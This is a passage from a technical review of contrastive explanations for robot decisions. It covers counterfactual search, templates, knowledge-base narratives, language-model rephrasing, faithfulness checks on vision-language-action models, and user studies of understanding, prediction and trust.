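All these methods look for small changes, but they count changes differently. Love and colleagues' program counts the variables that change, regardless of how much each one has to change. The delivery robot would have used B if it had fewer than 0.3 expected collisions, which counts as one change. It would also have used B with 0.35 expected collisions and one fewer private area, at a cost of 12.5. Those two changes might be easier to arrange, but a program that stops at single changes would never report them. On the campus map, the two staircases count as 14 changes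 only because the map divides them into 14 polygons.

The smallest change may also be useless in practice. One of the four changes in the London example was to close the Strand, a major road, which would make the person's route the fastest by removing a better one. In the memory exercise, "if the user had a better memory" can be a correct answer, but no caregiver can act on it. Love and colleagues suggest restricting the search to changes that are likely or that somebody could make, but their program doesn't do this.

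A model can be used to check whether an alternative is possible only if it includes the relevant obstacles. *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation* (2026) describes a search for better paths for a robot being followed by a person. People rated the robot as more competent on the new paths than on its original ones. But the causal model left out walls and other pedestrians so that it would work with little data, so some of the new paths might be impossible in a real building.

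A question often has many equally small answers. The memory exercise produced between 1 and 37 per question, with an average of 19 for users with no memory, because memory affects many parts of the task. One question about the campus map had 22 answers. Showing all of them may make the robot's decision harder to understand. Brandão and colleagues asked 19 people who knew about path planning to guess which of two paths was faster, with explanations after each guess. The median score was 80% for people who saw one answer each time and 65% for people who saw them all. These groups had only 12 or 13 people each, but it is plausible that 22 maps are more confusing than one.

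Naming a specific foil shortens the list of answers. In the 2024 paper on the robot that talks to passers-by, Love and colleagues tested the program with a camera at the end of an office hallway, with three people in view. The system decided to attract person C's attention, and the question "why?" had 11 answers. One was that C was more than 1.25 metres away. If C had been closer, the system would have treated the conversation as already under way, which would have changed its action but not the person it chose.

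The question "Why not person A?" had only two answers, that A wasn't in a group with the robot and that A's engagement was low. Changing either would have led the robot to continue a conversation with A or to win back A's attention. To find out why the robot didn't try to start a conversation with A, the user had to name that action as well as the person. No single change would then have been enough to make the robot choose it. For example, one answer was that A wasn't looking at the camera and the system had very low confidence in A's pose.

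Someone also has to decide how far back the program should look for causes. The robot avoided B because of the crowd, the crowd was there because of lunch, and the robot was out at lunchtime only because the parcel arrived late. Love and colleagues let the person decide how far to go by asking why about any answer. If the caregiver asks why the user's frustration was 0.8 rather than 0.7, the program can search the previous run through the tree. This seems sensible because a caregiver may want to stop at the user's mood, while an engineer may want to know whether the robot caused it.

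### When to answer with a condition

Stating the condition under which the robot would have chosen the alternative can show people what to change. "The robot would have used B if B had been clear" suggests that the office manager could move the delivery to after lunch, whereas "B would have had more collisions" doesn't suggest any change. Conditions also suit robots that never predict consequences, such as one whose behaviour tree only checks whether B is clear.

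A condition is less helpful for judging whether the decision was sensible, because it gives the robot's rule but not the reason for it. If the designer of the memory exercise had mistakenly typed 0.7 instead of 0.9, the explanation would look just as reasonable.

People may also think that a condition reveals the robot's preference. If the robot in the entrance hall explains that it would have addressed person C if C had been more engaged, somebody could take this to mean that it wanted to talk to C and settled for A. Love and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason such statements didn't help people in their public experiment.

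A condition also describes only one occasion, with everything else unchanged. For example, the exercise ends after a maximum number of sequences even if the user is calm, so a caregiver would be wrong to conclude that the robot will always repeat a sequence as long as frustration stays at 0.7 or lower.

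## Wording the answer and checking that it is true of the robot

Suppose a program calculates that corridor B would have saved the delivery robot 5 minutes but added 0.4 expected collisions and 3 private areas. Somebody still has to decide how the robot should phrase this, how much to include, and whether the person wants to hear it. The word "because" needs particular care, since a sentence can describe both corridors correctly and still give the wrong reason for the choice.

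### Templates

The simplest way to word the answer is with a template, a fixed sentence with gaps for the program to fill in, like the earlier one for what an alternative would gain and lose. A template can't add facts that its designer or the program didn't supply, but the designer has to decide in advance which facts matter and how to describe them.

Korpan, Epstein and colleagues (2017), in *WHY*, wrote templates for an indoor robot that finds its way without a map. The robot chooses its next move by adding up scores from several "Advisors", small procedures that each rate every possible move from 0 to 10 on one consideration. In their worked example, a person asks why the robot didn't make a different move:

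| Aim of the Advisor | Chosen move | Alternative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get close to the target | 10 | 1 | +9 |
| Keep away from obstacles | 10 | 8 | +2 |
| Head for well-used areas | 2 | 0 | +2 |
| Go somewhere new | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| Total | 22 | 19 | +3 |

The robot answers that the alternative would have let them go somewhere new, but it felt "slightly more strongly" about the chosen move, which gets them closer to the target.

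To keep the answer short, the program leaves out Advisors that rated the two moves similarly. Here that removes the two small advantages that decided the choice. The remaining reasons, +9 and −10, are both true, but together they favour the alternative by one point, so they don't explain the choice. The method of Juozapaitis and colleagues adds advantages until they outweigh the losses, so it would have included a second advantage.

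The words "slightly more" also depend on moves outside the question. The program divides the difference between the totals of the two moves being compared by the standard deviation of the totals for all the moves. The four moves had totals of 5, 19, 21 and 22, so the result is 3 ÷ 7.9, or about 0.38. Anything up to 0.75 becomes "slightly more", and anything above 1.5 becomes "much more". Without the move that scored 5, the result would be 1.96 and the wording would change to "much more strongly", even though the totals of the two moves being compared would be the same.

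Korpan and colleagues chose these cut-offs by looking through thousands of decisions, and planned to adjust them after tests with people. In simulation, the program averaged less than 3 milliseconds per explanation, and the text scored at about a sixth-grade reading level on a standard formula. Neither figure measures whether a listener would correctly understand the robot's preferences.

### Narratives from a knowledge base

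Instead of writing a template for every kind of difference, a designer can store facts about the plans and let a program pick out the ones that differ. *Ontological foundations for contrastive explanatory narration of robot plans* does this with an ontology, a formal vocabulary for things and the relations between them. In its example, somebody asks a robot for a drink. Bringing tea takes 6 tasks and costs 27, while bringing cola takes 8 tasks and costs 59. The program removes whatever the two plans have in common and turns the rest into sentences, at one of three levels of detail:

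- Level 1 gives only the relations between the plans, such as that bringing tea is cheaper.
- Level 2 adds the properties and tasks of each plan.
- Level 3 adds facts about those properties and tasks, such as the actual costs.

The wording stays close to the stored facts. One narrative begins, "'bringing tea' is better plan than and is cheaper plan than 'bringing cola'."

The paper's tests used 30 pairs of plans for problems from planning competitions. A level 3 narrative would take just over 4 minutes to listen to, compared with 13 minutes for separate descriptions of the two plans. Level 2 would take about 100 seconds and level 1 about 9. The paper suggests starting with level 1 and giving more detail on request, which seems right, since few people would stand and listen for 4 minutes. Restricting the narrative to cost, duration and number of tasks also shortens it, from 15 facts to 7 in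 the drinks example.

Each pair had plans for two different problems, so the tests measure length but not whether a narrative answers anyone's "why?". The program may also give no verdict when a person most needs one. Under the paper's default rule, a plan is better only if it has a lower cost, a shorter duration and fewer tasks. Corridor A has the lower cost and B the shorter duration, so the narrative would list the differences without calling either plan better. Designers can substitute their own rule, but the explanation is true of the robot only if the robot uses that rule to choose.

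### Rephrasing with a language model

In *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to make narratives of this kind shorter and easier to read while keeping their meaning. They recorded 18 runs of a task in which a person and a robot inspect metal cases for computer drives, and compared every pair of runs, 153 in all. In a separate test, they asked the model to shorten its own text.

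| Level of detail | Words in the narrative | Words after rephrasing | Words after a request to shorten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 19 | 17 |
| 2 | 742 | 105 | 63 |
| 3 | 1,789 | 132 | 61 |

Readability scores improved at levels 2 and 3. The clear exception was a 4,876-word narrative whose 941-word bullet-point version scored even worse than the original. Generating an explanation took roughly 10 to 20 seconds.

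To check that the meaning was preserved, the researchers compared how often each word appeared in the two texts. Average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match. This measure can't detect the most damaging mistake, a reversed comparison, because "plan X is faster than plan Y" and "plan Y is faster than plan X" contain the same words and would match perfectly. A better check would extract every number and comparison from the new text and look them up in the knowledge base, which already stores them in machine-readable form.

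These comparisons answer what Miller calls bi-factual questions, because both runs happened. In one example, the robot was unsure about a case and left it for the person three times in the second run and never in the first. The text reports these counts as costs but doesn't explain why the robot was unsure only in the second run. The knowledge base didn't contain the reason, so better wording couldn't supply it.

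### When to speak

A robot that explained every turn would be a nuisance. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, asked 33 people about a kitchen robot that did unexpected things, such as going to the dishwasher before picking up the cups, because it couldn't open the door while holding anything. Each additional point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3. But even people who were not surprised at all had about a 42% chance of wanting one, according to the fitted formula.

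Participants also rated the usefulness of different explanations from 1 to 5. Explanations that gave the key circumstances averaged 4.4, long lists of the robot's beliefs averaged 3.9, and statements of only the overall goal averaged 1.6. The low rating for the goal alone would be expected if people have an alternative in mind, since picking up the cups first would have served the same goal.

Wang and colleagues' program decides when the robot should speak by keeping a list, for each action, of the actions that the person expects next. If the robot's next action isn't on the list, the robot explains it and the program adds it to the list. The delivery robot would explain itself the first time it left the post room and entered corridor A, and never again. That could be a mistake on a day when B is visibly empty and everybody expects the robot to use it, because what surprises people depends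 on the circumstances as well as on the order of the actions. The list might also help in choosing the foil, since an action that the person expected and the robot didn't take is a good candidate.

A robot can also speak before it acts. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) looks for the fewest actions the robot can announce to bring the person's expectations close enough to its plan. An early warning of a failure is more useful than an explanation afterwards, but LeMasurier (2024) points out that a behaviour tree alone lets the robot explain a failure only once it has happened. Love and colleagues describe an extension that monitors the assumptions behind the robot's actions, so the robot can predict some failures and explain them in advance.

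### What "because" adds

"The robot selected A because B would have had more collisions" implies that this comparison led to the choice. That is true of a planner that compared the predicted collisions for A and B. But a learned policy may turn a camera image directly into "enter A" without estimating anything about B. A program can still simulate a trip through B and count the collisions, but the explanation is then a justification made after the choice, even if the prediction is correct.

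The comparison may have taken place during training, however. If the policy often tried B then, and the collisions there made it less likely to choose B, collisions do explain why it now prefers A. An accurate explanation would be "The robot learned to avoid B because it had more collisions there during training." The evidence for this has to come from the training records, since a simulation of today's trip can't provide it.

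Without such evidence, the robot can leave out the "because" and say, "I went through A. In a simulation, B was faster but had more collisions." That is still enough for a person to judge whether A was a good choice.

### Three checks

A natural first check is to rerun the decision with the foil forced, using the same map, sensor readings and software. For the delivery robot's planner, this should return a cost of 15 for B and show which items make it higher than 13. If it returns 12, B was the better option and the explanation is wrong. A second check is to rerun the decision with nothing forced. If the robot now selects B, chance or some unrecorded input affected the original choice. With a learned policy, forcing B can refute the claim that B would have been worse, but it can't show that the policy took this into account.

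The next check is to change the stated condition and see whether the robot's choice changes. Suppose the explanation is that B crosses too many private areas. If the robot uses the cost formula, reducing the number of private areas B crosses from 5 to 2 lowers B's cost to 12, and the robot selects B. But if the robot uses a behaviour tree that only checks B for people, it will still select A, so the private areas weren't the reason.

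The stated reason can be true even if the robot's choice doesn't change. If B is also locked, clearing the crowd alone makes no difference, so the check has to change both conditions together.

Finally, somebody should test whether the predicted outcome occurs, either in simulation or by sending the robot through B. One trip is too few to test a forecast of 0.5 collisions per trip, but if 100 trips lead to 10 collisions instead of about 50, the forecast was wrong. The explanation may still be faithful, because a wrong forecast can be the robot's real reason, as with the rescue system that relied on the wrong speed for an ambulance. Real trips are a stronger test than simulation, because a simulator with the same faulty crowd model as the robot would make the same mistake.

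### Asking a language model for the reason

An alternative is to skip these steps, give a language model the robot's records and ask it for the reason. Love and colleagues tried this by repeating their memory exercise test, in which they changed one attribute of a simulated user. They gave the language models a description of the task, the behaviour tree, the rules for how the variables affect one another, the robot's records and some examples of correct explanations.

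| Method | Found the changed attribute | Runs with a non-existent variable | Average seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love and colleagues' search | 100% | None | 0.5 |
| phi4, asked for one reason | 6% | 188 of 190 | 2.3 |
| phi4, asked for several | 20% | 161 of 195 | 4.3 |
| deepseek-r1:32b, asked for one reason | 45% | 8 of 195 | 14.3 |
| deepseek-r1:32b, asked for several | 53% | 31 of 179 | 23.8 |

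The first column slightly understates how well the language models did, because a question could have many correct answers, and a model that could give only one might give a different correct one. But even in the best case, only 59% of the models' reasons were valid causes. Some of the non-existent variables had almost the right name, such as "UserEngagementLevel" instead of "UserEngagement", while others, such as "SequenceEffectiveness", had no counterpart in the robot.

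Love and colleagues conclude that the language models are "vastly inferior" to their method. This is fair for the two models they tested, but both are small and about two years old, and current models would probably do much better. The researchers acknowledge that splitting the work into steps might give better results than one long prompt, but they expect invented details to remain a problem. They suggest using language models to translate a person's question into a formal query and to word the answer, while the search finds the reason. This division of labour makes sense however good the models get, because the search tests each reason by changing it, which a language model doesn't do if it only reads the records.

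Love and colleagues report that, in a user study of an earlier system, explanations written by a language model from a behaviour tree were less understandable and less trustworthy than template-based ones. This is a reason not to rely too much on the readability scores reported by Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues, who didn't test their explanations on people.

### Robots that write out their reasoning

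A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes in camera images and an instruction and produces a robot's movements. Some of these models write a few sentences of reasoning before each action. This reasoning can improve the robot's performance without reflecting how the robot chose its action, so it may not be a true explanation even though it looks like one. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction.

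They studied models that drive cars. In their definition, faithful reasoning forms a chain:

camera image → description of the scene → justification → manoeuvre → path of the car

The definition requires each step to depend only on the one before it. If somebody overwrites the manoeuvre "keep lane" with "turn right", the car's path has to turn right. Taken literally, the definition is too strict, because a car also needs the image to determine where the road goes. But overwriting a step is still a good test of whether the path depends on the stated manoeuvre, even if the car also uses the image.

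Because this test is impractical throughout training, Foutter and colleagues trained a second model to judge whether five pairs of steps are consistent, and rewarded the driving model for consistency. On driving data from Germany, all five pairs were consistent in 61% of cases, compared with 43% for a model trained only to drive accurately. The paths became slightly less accurate. A model that reasoned faithfully would always pass these checks, but so would one that chose its path directly from the image and wrote reasoning to match.

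They then edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. Their model's path was appropriate to the hazard in 32% of cases, and its reasoning was in 18%. Both were appropriate, and the reasoning correctly explained the path, in only 8%. So when the car reacted to a hazard, its text usually didn't give the right explanation. The paper describes the 8% as 1.6 times the result for Alpamayo 1.5, a leading open model for driving, but that is about five scenes compared with three.

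In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) replaced mistaken reasoning with correct reasoning and checked whether the robot's actions changed. In one case, Alpamayo was turning left at a junction and wrote that it would accelerate because the light for traffic going straight was green. When the researchers replaced this with text about the yellow left-turn arrow, the car slowed down to stop. In another case, DeepThinkVLA, a model controlling a robot arm, wrote that it was already holding a box of cream cheese. Correcting this made little difference to the arm's movements.

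They also built a program that steers a model towards correct reasoning as it writes. For Alpamayo, steering raised the share of correct reasoning from 76% to 90% and cut the collision rate by 30% on 300 difficult clips. They chose clips in which the unsteered car had strayed far from the correct path, so it might have done somewhat better on a second try anyway. But steering also beat choosing the best of four attempts at the reasoning. For DeepThinkVLA, steering raised the accuracy of claims about what the arm was holding from 69% to 90%, but the success rate over 1,509 attempts hardly changed. An earlier study that Karnik and colleagues cite found that the same model's actions depended on which objects the text mentioned, but not on spatial terms or the order of the steps.

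Another test is to cut the reasoning short. *Fast ECoT* (2025) makes a robot act after only some of its reasoning steps and measures how much the action differs from the one it would have taken after all of them. The difference was notably small when the robot did no reasoning, probably because the underlying model had originally learned to act without any. A large difference would show that the reasoning text affects the action, but not that the robot chose the action for the reason given.

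*Do What You Say* (2025) addresses the gap between a robot's written plan and what its movements achieve. Karnik and colleagues describe a method for selecting actions that follow the written plan. This makes the plan a better predictor of what the robot will do next, but the robot's stated reason for the plan could still be false.

Overwriting the text tests whether the text affects the car's action, while changing the scene tests whether the object named in the explanation does. Suppose a car slows down in direct response to a yellow arrow in the image and also generates text about the arrow. Overwriting the text would have no effect, but "it slowed down because the arrow was yellow" would still be true, and changing the arrow in the image would confirm it. Conversely, when Alpamayo drove on because of the green light, its text did influence its action, but the text was about the wrong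 light.

Even when the text affects the action, it may not answer a contrastive question. Alpamayo's reasoning at the junction gives a reason for accelerating but doesn't mention stopping, so it isn't evidence that the model compared the two. If a person asks afterwards why it didn't stop, the model has to write new text, which can't have influenced the earlier choice. The same is true of a language model that plans a robot's route and then has to explain it. But if a robot reliably follows its written reasoning, somebody can force the foil by overwriting "accelerate" with "stop" and see what the robot would have done. DeepThinkVLA largely ignored the corrections, so somebody would have to force its movement directly.

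## Testing whether the explanation helps people

An explanation can describe a robot's decision accurately without helping the person who asked for it. Some researchers have tested whether explanations help people judge a robot's choice, predict its behaviour or do the task better themselves. Others have asked people how well they understood, how much they trusted the robot or which explanation they liked. The two kinds of test often give different results. In one experiment, the explanation that led to the most correct answers was the one most people ranked last.

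### Judging whether the robot chose well

The clearest success comes from Sukkerd and colleagues, who asked 99 people whether a robot's route through a building was the best one available. Each person got a list of priorities expressed as prices, such as $1 per second of travel. Half of the routes came from a robot that had planned with the same priorities. For the rest, the robot had different priorities, and the person had to notice that a better route existed.

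Each of the 99 participants judged three routes. They saw each route on a map, with its travel time, expected collisions and intrusiveness. Fifty of them also got contrastive explanations, which compared the route with up to three alternatives.

The paper states that people with explanations were "3.8 times more likely to be correct", but the 3.8 refers to odds. Odds compare the chance of being right with the chance of being wrong, so a 75% chance of being right is the same as odds of 3 to 1. The statistical model in the paper gives the logarithm of the odds:

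log odds of a correct answer = 0.75 + 1.34 (with explanations) − 1.01 (if the robot's priorities differ)

Without explanations, and with matching priorities, the log odds are 0.75. That makes the odds 2.1 to 1, or a 68% chance of being right. Explanations multiply the odds by 3.8, to about 8 to 1, which is 89%. For a typical person and question, the model gives:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
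|---|---|---|
| Robot's priorities match the person's | 68% correct | 89% correct |
| Robot's priorities differ | 44% correct | 75% correct |

People with explanations were therefore 1.3 times as likely to be correct in the first case and 1.7 times in the second. The 3.8 is a ratio of odds, not probabilities, so multiplying 68% by it would give an impossible 258%. The effect is still large, though its size is uncertain. At the low end of the confidence interval, explanations only double the odds of being correct, which raises the 44% to 61%.

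The 44% is the most worrying number in the table, because random guessing would get 50%. Without explanations, people mostly failed to notice that the robot had the wrong priorities, and they were just as confident as when its priorities were right. Explanations also raised their confidence, from 2.8 to 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4.

It's less clear which part of the explanation helped. Only the group with explanations saw the alternative routes and their figures. Participants could use a calculator, so this group could calculate each alternative's cost and check whether it was cheaper than the robot's route. The sentences saying which trade-offs were "not worth" making may have added nothing. A third group that saw the same alternatives without those sentences would have shown whether the sentences helped.

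People may also have to judge who is to blame when something goes wrong. In a 2021 study of self-driving cars by Omeiza and colleagues, summarised by Winikoff, people given contrastive explanations were significantly better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss than people given ordinary "why" explanations. Their understanding of the car did not differ significantly.

### Predicting the robot's behaviour

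A person who understands why a robot did something should be better at predicting what it will do next. Love and colleagues tested this on passers-by with the robot in the university entrance hall, which ran for 32 hours over four days. They counted 92 people who had not used it before. Each saw a photo of the moment when the robot decided whom to address, along with one of three texts:

- The decision alone, such as "I tried to get Person A to talk to me."
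- The decision and a reason, such as that Person A was looking at the robot.
- The decision, the reason and an answer by condition, such as that the robot would otherwise have tried Person B.

The person then had to imagine that someone called Bob was also there and predict what the robot would do. A correct answer scored 1, a wrong answer −1 and "I don't know" 0. Choosing at random among the three possible decisions would give an average score of −0.33.

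The groups averaged 0.06, 0.23 and 0.03, in the order of the list. Love and colleagues report that the reason significantly improved people's predictions and that the answer by condition cancelled the benefit, but the averages look too close together to support that. Scores within each group had a standard deviation of about 0.9, and each group had only about 30 people, so the standard error of the difference between two groups is about 0.23. The differences are smaller than that, at 0.17 for the reason and 0.20 for the extra sentence, so an ordinary comparison would find no significant effect of either.

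Each participant also got only one question, and some questions were probably easier than others. Questions about distance averaged 0.37, while those about gaze, engagement and the robot's confidence in a person's pose each averaged slightly below zero.

Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, tested whether an agent is easier to predict when its explanation leaves out what a person already knows. Participants first memorised how a character called Alice moves through a maze. She goes up if her vertical position is below 10 and down otherwise, but stays put if something is in the way. Participants then saw decision trees describing another agent. A complete tree gave the agent's move in every case, while a contrastive tree gave the move only where it differed from Alice's and otherwise marked it as the same as hers.

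People generally answered faster, found the question easier, or both with the complete tree when it was the same size as the contrastive tree or smaller. When the contrastive tree was about half the size of the complete one, there was no significant difference. Remembering what Alice would do seems to have taken about as much effort as the shorter tree saved.

These trees describe what an agent does, not why, so the result may not apply to a single sentence about two corridors. The participants were also a select group, because Narayanan and colleagues excluded 36 of the 87 people for failing the practice questions. Still, the result is a warning about any explanation that relies on the person to fill in missing information. For example, "The same route as yesterday, except that I avoided the break room" is short, but it only helps somebody who remembers yesterday's route.

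Amitai and colleagues asked people to work out the priorities of three simulated cars. For each car, participants watched four scenes and then said which of two things, such as high speed or changing lanes, mattered more to its driving. The explanations were a video of the car's second-best action, a bar chart of the car's expected rewards, or both. One group in the first study saw only the scenes.

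| Explanation | First study (115 people) | Second study (49 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes only | 31% correct | Not tested |
| Video of the second-best action | 42% | 40% |
| Reward chart | 45% | 48% |
| Both | 64% | 63% |

Combining the two explanations clearly worked best in both studies. The paper says each explanation alone also did better than random, which would require the questions to have more than two possible answers, since guessing between two gives 50%.

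Amitai and colleagues conclude that the video and the chart complement each other. That's plausible, but the group that saw both also got a different chart. The chart shown alone gave the expected rewards only for the action the car took. The chart shown with the video also gave them for the second-best action, so people could compare the two actions on each type of reward. Some or all of the improvement may have come from the better chart. Testing a group with the two-action chart and no video would have shown how much the video added.

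Understanding an agent's behaviour better doesn't always help people make decisions about it. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) used altered images to explain game-playing agents. The images helped people understand the agents' strategies, but didn't help them choose the right agent for a particular job.

### Learning to do the task

Someone who works with a robot for months might want to get better at the job, for example at planning delivery routes when the robot is out of service. Buçinca and colleagues tested this kind of learning with 628 people, using the exercise recommendations described earlier. People first chose exercises for five fictional characters without help, then for 14 with help from an AI that was right for 10 of them, and finally for five more without help.

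One group got an ordinary explanation, which only gave reasons for the AI's choice. Three groups got a contrastive explanation. The foil came from the model of what people would choose in one group, from the person's own earlier answer in another, and from a random draw in the third. A fifth group had no AI.

| Help during the 14 tasks | Correct afterwards, without help | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
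|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, predicted foil | 47% | 58% |
| Contrastive, person's own answer as foil | 43% | 59% |
| Contrastive, random foil | 41% | 54% |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% | 58% |
| No AI | 32% | Not applicable |

The first column adjusts for how well people did at the start. Contrastive explanations with a predicted foil led to significantly more learning than ordinary ones. The gain of 8 percentage points is less than half a question on a five-question test taken immediately afterwards. But people received explanations on only 14 tasks, and a small gain might add up over months of work.

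The choice of foil probably matters, but the evidence is weaker because the difference between predicted and random foils was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). A random foil was still one of seven exercises that might suit the character to some extent. For a robot, a random alternative could be useless, such as driving into a cupboard, so the difference might be larger.

More surprisingly, people's own answers didn't make better foils than the predicted ones. One reason may be that people often picked the same exercise as the AI, which left nothing to contrast, so they got an ordinary explanation. People who chose first also felt less competent and less free to decide than those who saw a contrastive explanation before choosing, perhaps because they kept seeing explanations of why they were wrong.

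The comparison with the group that had no AI is less reliable than the others because Buçinca and colleagues removed people with fewer than 20% correct answers only from the four groups that had AI help. Leaving the weakest people in the group without AI makes the help look better. The comparisons among the four types of explanation don't have this problem, since the same rule applied to all of them.

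Contrastive explanations also helped some people more than others. With the predicted foil, people who scored high on a test of open-minded thinking got 52% right afterwards, compared with 42% for those who scored low.

### Feeling that one understands

Asking people whether they understand is much easier than testing them, but their answers can be misleading. In the exercise study, there was almost no correlation (0.01) between how much people learned and how competent they felt.

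Chen and colleagues relied on ratings for most of their results. They showed 100 people three maps with a robot's route and seven explanations for each map, ranging from no explanation to one that combined all their measures. People rated from 1 to 5 how well they understood each explanation and how much they trusted it to be correct.

Adding a reason to a single move, such as that it "leads to the shortest route", raised understanding. Describing only the critical moves lowered it, compared with describing every move. Chen and colleagues predicted that the combined explanation would increase understanding. It didn't, but people spent less time on it than on the description of every move. In their summary, they still state that contrastive explanations increase understanding, which is true of the reasons attached to single moves but not of the complete method.

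The statistics overstate the strength of the evidence. Each of 100 people gave 21 ratings, and the tests treated all 2,100 as independent. But a person who likes long descriptions will probably rate them highly on all three maps, so those ratings count as three pieces of evidence when they're closer to one. The study also can't show whether naming an alternative helps, because none of the example explanations named one.

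The second study in Krarup and colleagues' 2021 paper had the same problem. Twenty people asked questions about the plan for Tom and Jerry's warehouse. Ten saw each hypothetical plan beside the original with differences and costs highlighted, and the other ten saw the two plans without highlighting. Median satisfaction was 4 out of 5 with highlighting and 3 without.

The paper reports a p-value of about one in ten million for this difference. With a t-value of 5.57 and 20 people, it should be closer to 3 in 100,000. The reported figure matches about 160 independent answers, so the test seems to have counted each person's response to each questionnaire statement separately. The difference may well be real, but each group had only ten people. Because both groups got contrastive answers, the study can show whether highlighting helps but not whether contrast does.

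These participants' comments are more useful than the p-value. They liked seeing how their suggestion changed the plan, but some also wanted to know the rules behind it. One expected "an argument for the usage of one thing over anything else".

Winikoff found little effect on self-rated understanding. Contrastive explanations got higher ratings than full ones in one of six scenarios (p = 0.04), and the other five showed no significant difference.

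### Trust

Winikoff's study is the main evidence that contrastive explanations increase trust. It included 104 people, who read about a robot making pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone. One group got full explanations, one got contrastive explanations and one got none. These are the median trust scores out of 5:

| Explanation | Pancake robot | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 3.5 | 3.67 |
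| None | 3.33 | 3.5 |
| Full | 3.0 or 3.17 | 3.17 or 3.0 |

The last row has two values in each column because the paper gives 3.0 for the pancake robot and 3.17 for the drone in one place, and the reverse in another. Full explanations rank last with either set of values.

The difference between contrastive and full explanations was significant for both systems, with p-values of 0.009 and 0.04. Neither kind differed significantly from no explanation. So the result could mean that contrastive explanations build trust, or that full explanations damage it and contrastive ones do not. In two scenarios, people given full explanations were significantly less sure that the system had acted correctly than people given none.

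Even this result may not be reliable. Winikoff compared the two explanation groups in 26 tests, covering trust, quality, level of detail, understanding and belief that the system was right. Five of the p-values were below 0.05, where chance alone would produce one or two. None would pass a strict correction for 26 tests, which requires a p-value below about 0.002, because the smallest was 0.005. Winikoff also excluded 27 people whose answers to a short and a long trust questionnaire didn't agree, which is risky in a study that measures trust.

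The drone's full explanations may also have put people off because some of them didn't match what it was doing. In two of the three scenarios, the drone was delivering supplies, but its full explanation included "I have a task to guide the first responder", which the contrastive explanations left out. Anyone who noticed the mismatch had good reason to trust the drone less.

Even if contrastive explanations do increase trust, that is good only when the robot deserves it. The robot or drone acted sensibly in all six scenarios, so more trust always looked like an improvement. An explanation that made people trust everything, including a drone that abandoned a responder for no reason, would have scored even better.

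A more useful measure is how often people accept the robot's choice when it is right, minus how often they accept it when it is wrong. The percentages from Sukkerd and colleagues can be turned into this measure, because a person who wrongly judged a route to be the best had accepted a bad route:

| | Accepted a good route | Accepted a bad route | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 68% | 56% | 12 points |
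| With explanations | 89% | 25% | 64 points |

The explanations made people accept good routes more often and bad routes much less often. A trust questionnaire with an equal number of good and bad routes might not have shown this, because the two changes partly cancel out.

In the exercise study, by contrast, people followed the AI's wrong advice 58% of the time, both with ordinary explanations and with contrastive ones that used a predicted foil. Judging from the accuracy figures, they followed its correct advice about 73% of the time, only about 15 points more. On the questions where the AI was wrong, people with its help got 14% of the answers right, while people without it got 29%. People who followed the wrong advice more often also gave higher ratings of how connected they felt to the AI, which included questions about trust.

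The two studies' results probably differ because people could check the route explanations more easily than the exercise explanations. The routes came with figures, and people had a price list to judge them by. The exercise explanations gave reasons that would sound sensible to someone who knew little about exercise. Also, whenever the AI recommended a wrong exercise, the study was designed so that the foil was wrong too, so people were comparing two bad options with an argument for one of them. A contrast with the right exercise might have helped them notice the mistake.

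### Preference

People don't consistently prefer contrastive explanations. In Winikoff's study, all participants compared a full and a contrastive explanation for each of the six scenarios. They preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two others, the flipped pancake and the drone with the low battery, both discussed earlier. They had no significant preference in the remaining two. These results are stronger than the ones about trust, because all four significant p-values were below 0.004.

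van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of explanations for the agent that crosses a grid with traps and a monster, and asked which explanation helped more. Afterwards, people said what had influenced their choices. They tended to favour explanations that covered the agent's whole strategy and gave plenty of information. As van der Waa and colleagues note, explanations of a single move may have seemed trivial, because the best move was usually obvious. Some of the explanations were contrastive and others weren't, but contrast was not among the properties that people could name as a reason for their choice.

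Chen and colleagues also found that most people preferred more information. When asked to choose, 58% chose a description of every move and 26% chose a description of only the critical moves.

People's preferences are a poor guide to which explanations help them. In the second study by Amitai and colleagues, 57% of people ranked the video first, although it led to the fewest correct answers. The combination led to the most, but 53% ranked it last. They always saw it last, so tiredness may explain some of the low rankings. In the first study, people who got no explanation gave the fewest correct answers but the highest satisfaction ratings, at 5.4 out of 7, though the differences in satisfaction weren't significant. Participants in the study of altered game images were also unsatisfied with explanations that had helped them, and some complained about flaws in the images.

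Preference still matters because people can ignore a robot's explanations, and an ignored explanation can't help them. But a designer who picks the most popular explanation could easily choose one that people like but that doesn't help them.

### A plan for a better test

Suppose the office manager wants to know whether the delivery robot's contrastive explanations help staff decide when to overrule it. A good test would have at least four groups, all of which see the robot's chosen route:

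- The first gets nothing else.
- The second gets the minutes, expected collisions and private areas for both corridors, without any explanation.
- The third gets the full trace.
- The fourth gets the contrastive explanation, with the same figures as the second group.

The experiment by Sukkerd and colleagues did not include the second group. If that group does as well as the fourth, the robot could simply display a table.

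Before the robot's choice appears, each person should mark the route they expect it to take. The program can then give half of the fourth group an explanation with that route as the foil, and the other half an explanation with some other valid foil, such as waiting for the crowd to clear. Comparing the halves would show how much less an explanation helps when its foil isn't the route the person expected. People who expected the route the robot took have no foil of this kind, so the analysis should treat them separately. A few people should skip the marking step, since answering first may change how people react.

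The main task should have right and wrong answers. As in the price list experiment, people could get fixed priorities and decide whether to accept each trip or overrule the robot. They could then predict the robot's route on some new trips, without any explanations. For people who will set up the robot, a third task could be to correct it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) has a good way to score this. Participants demonstrated better movements to a real robot arm, and the researchers trained a new reward function on these demonstrations. They then used the true reward to score the resulting movements.

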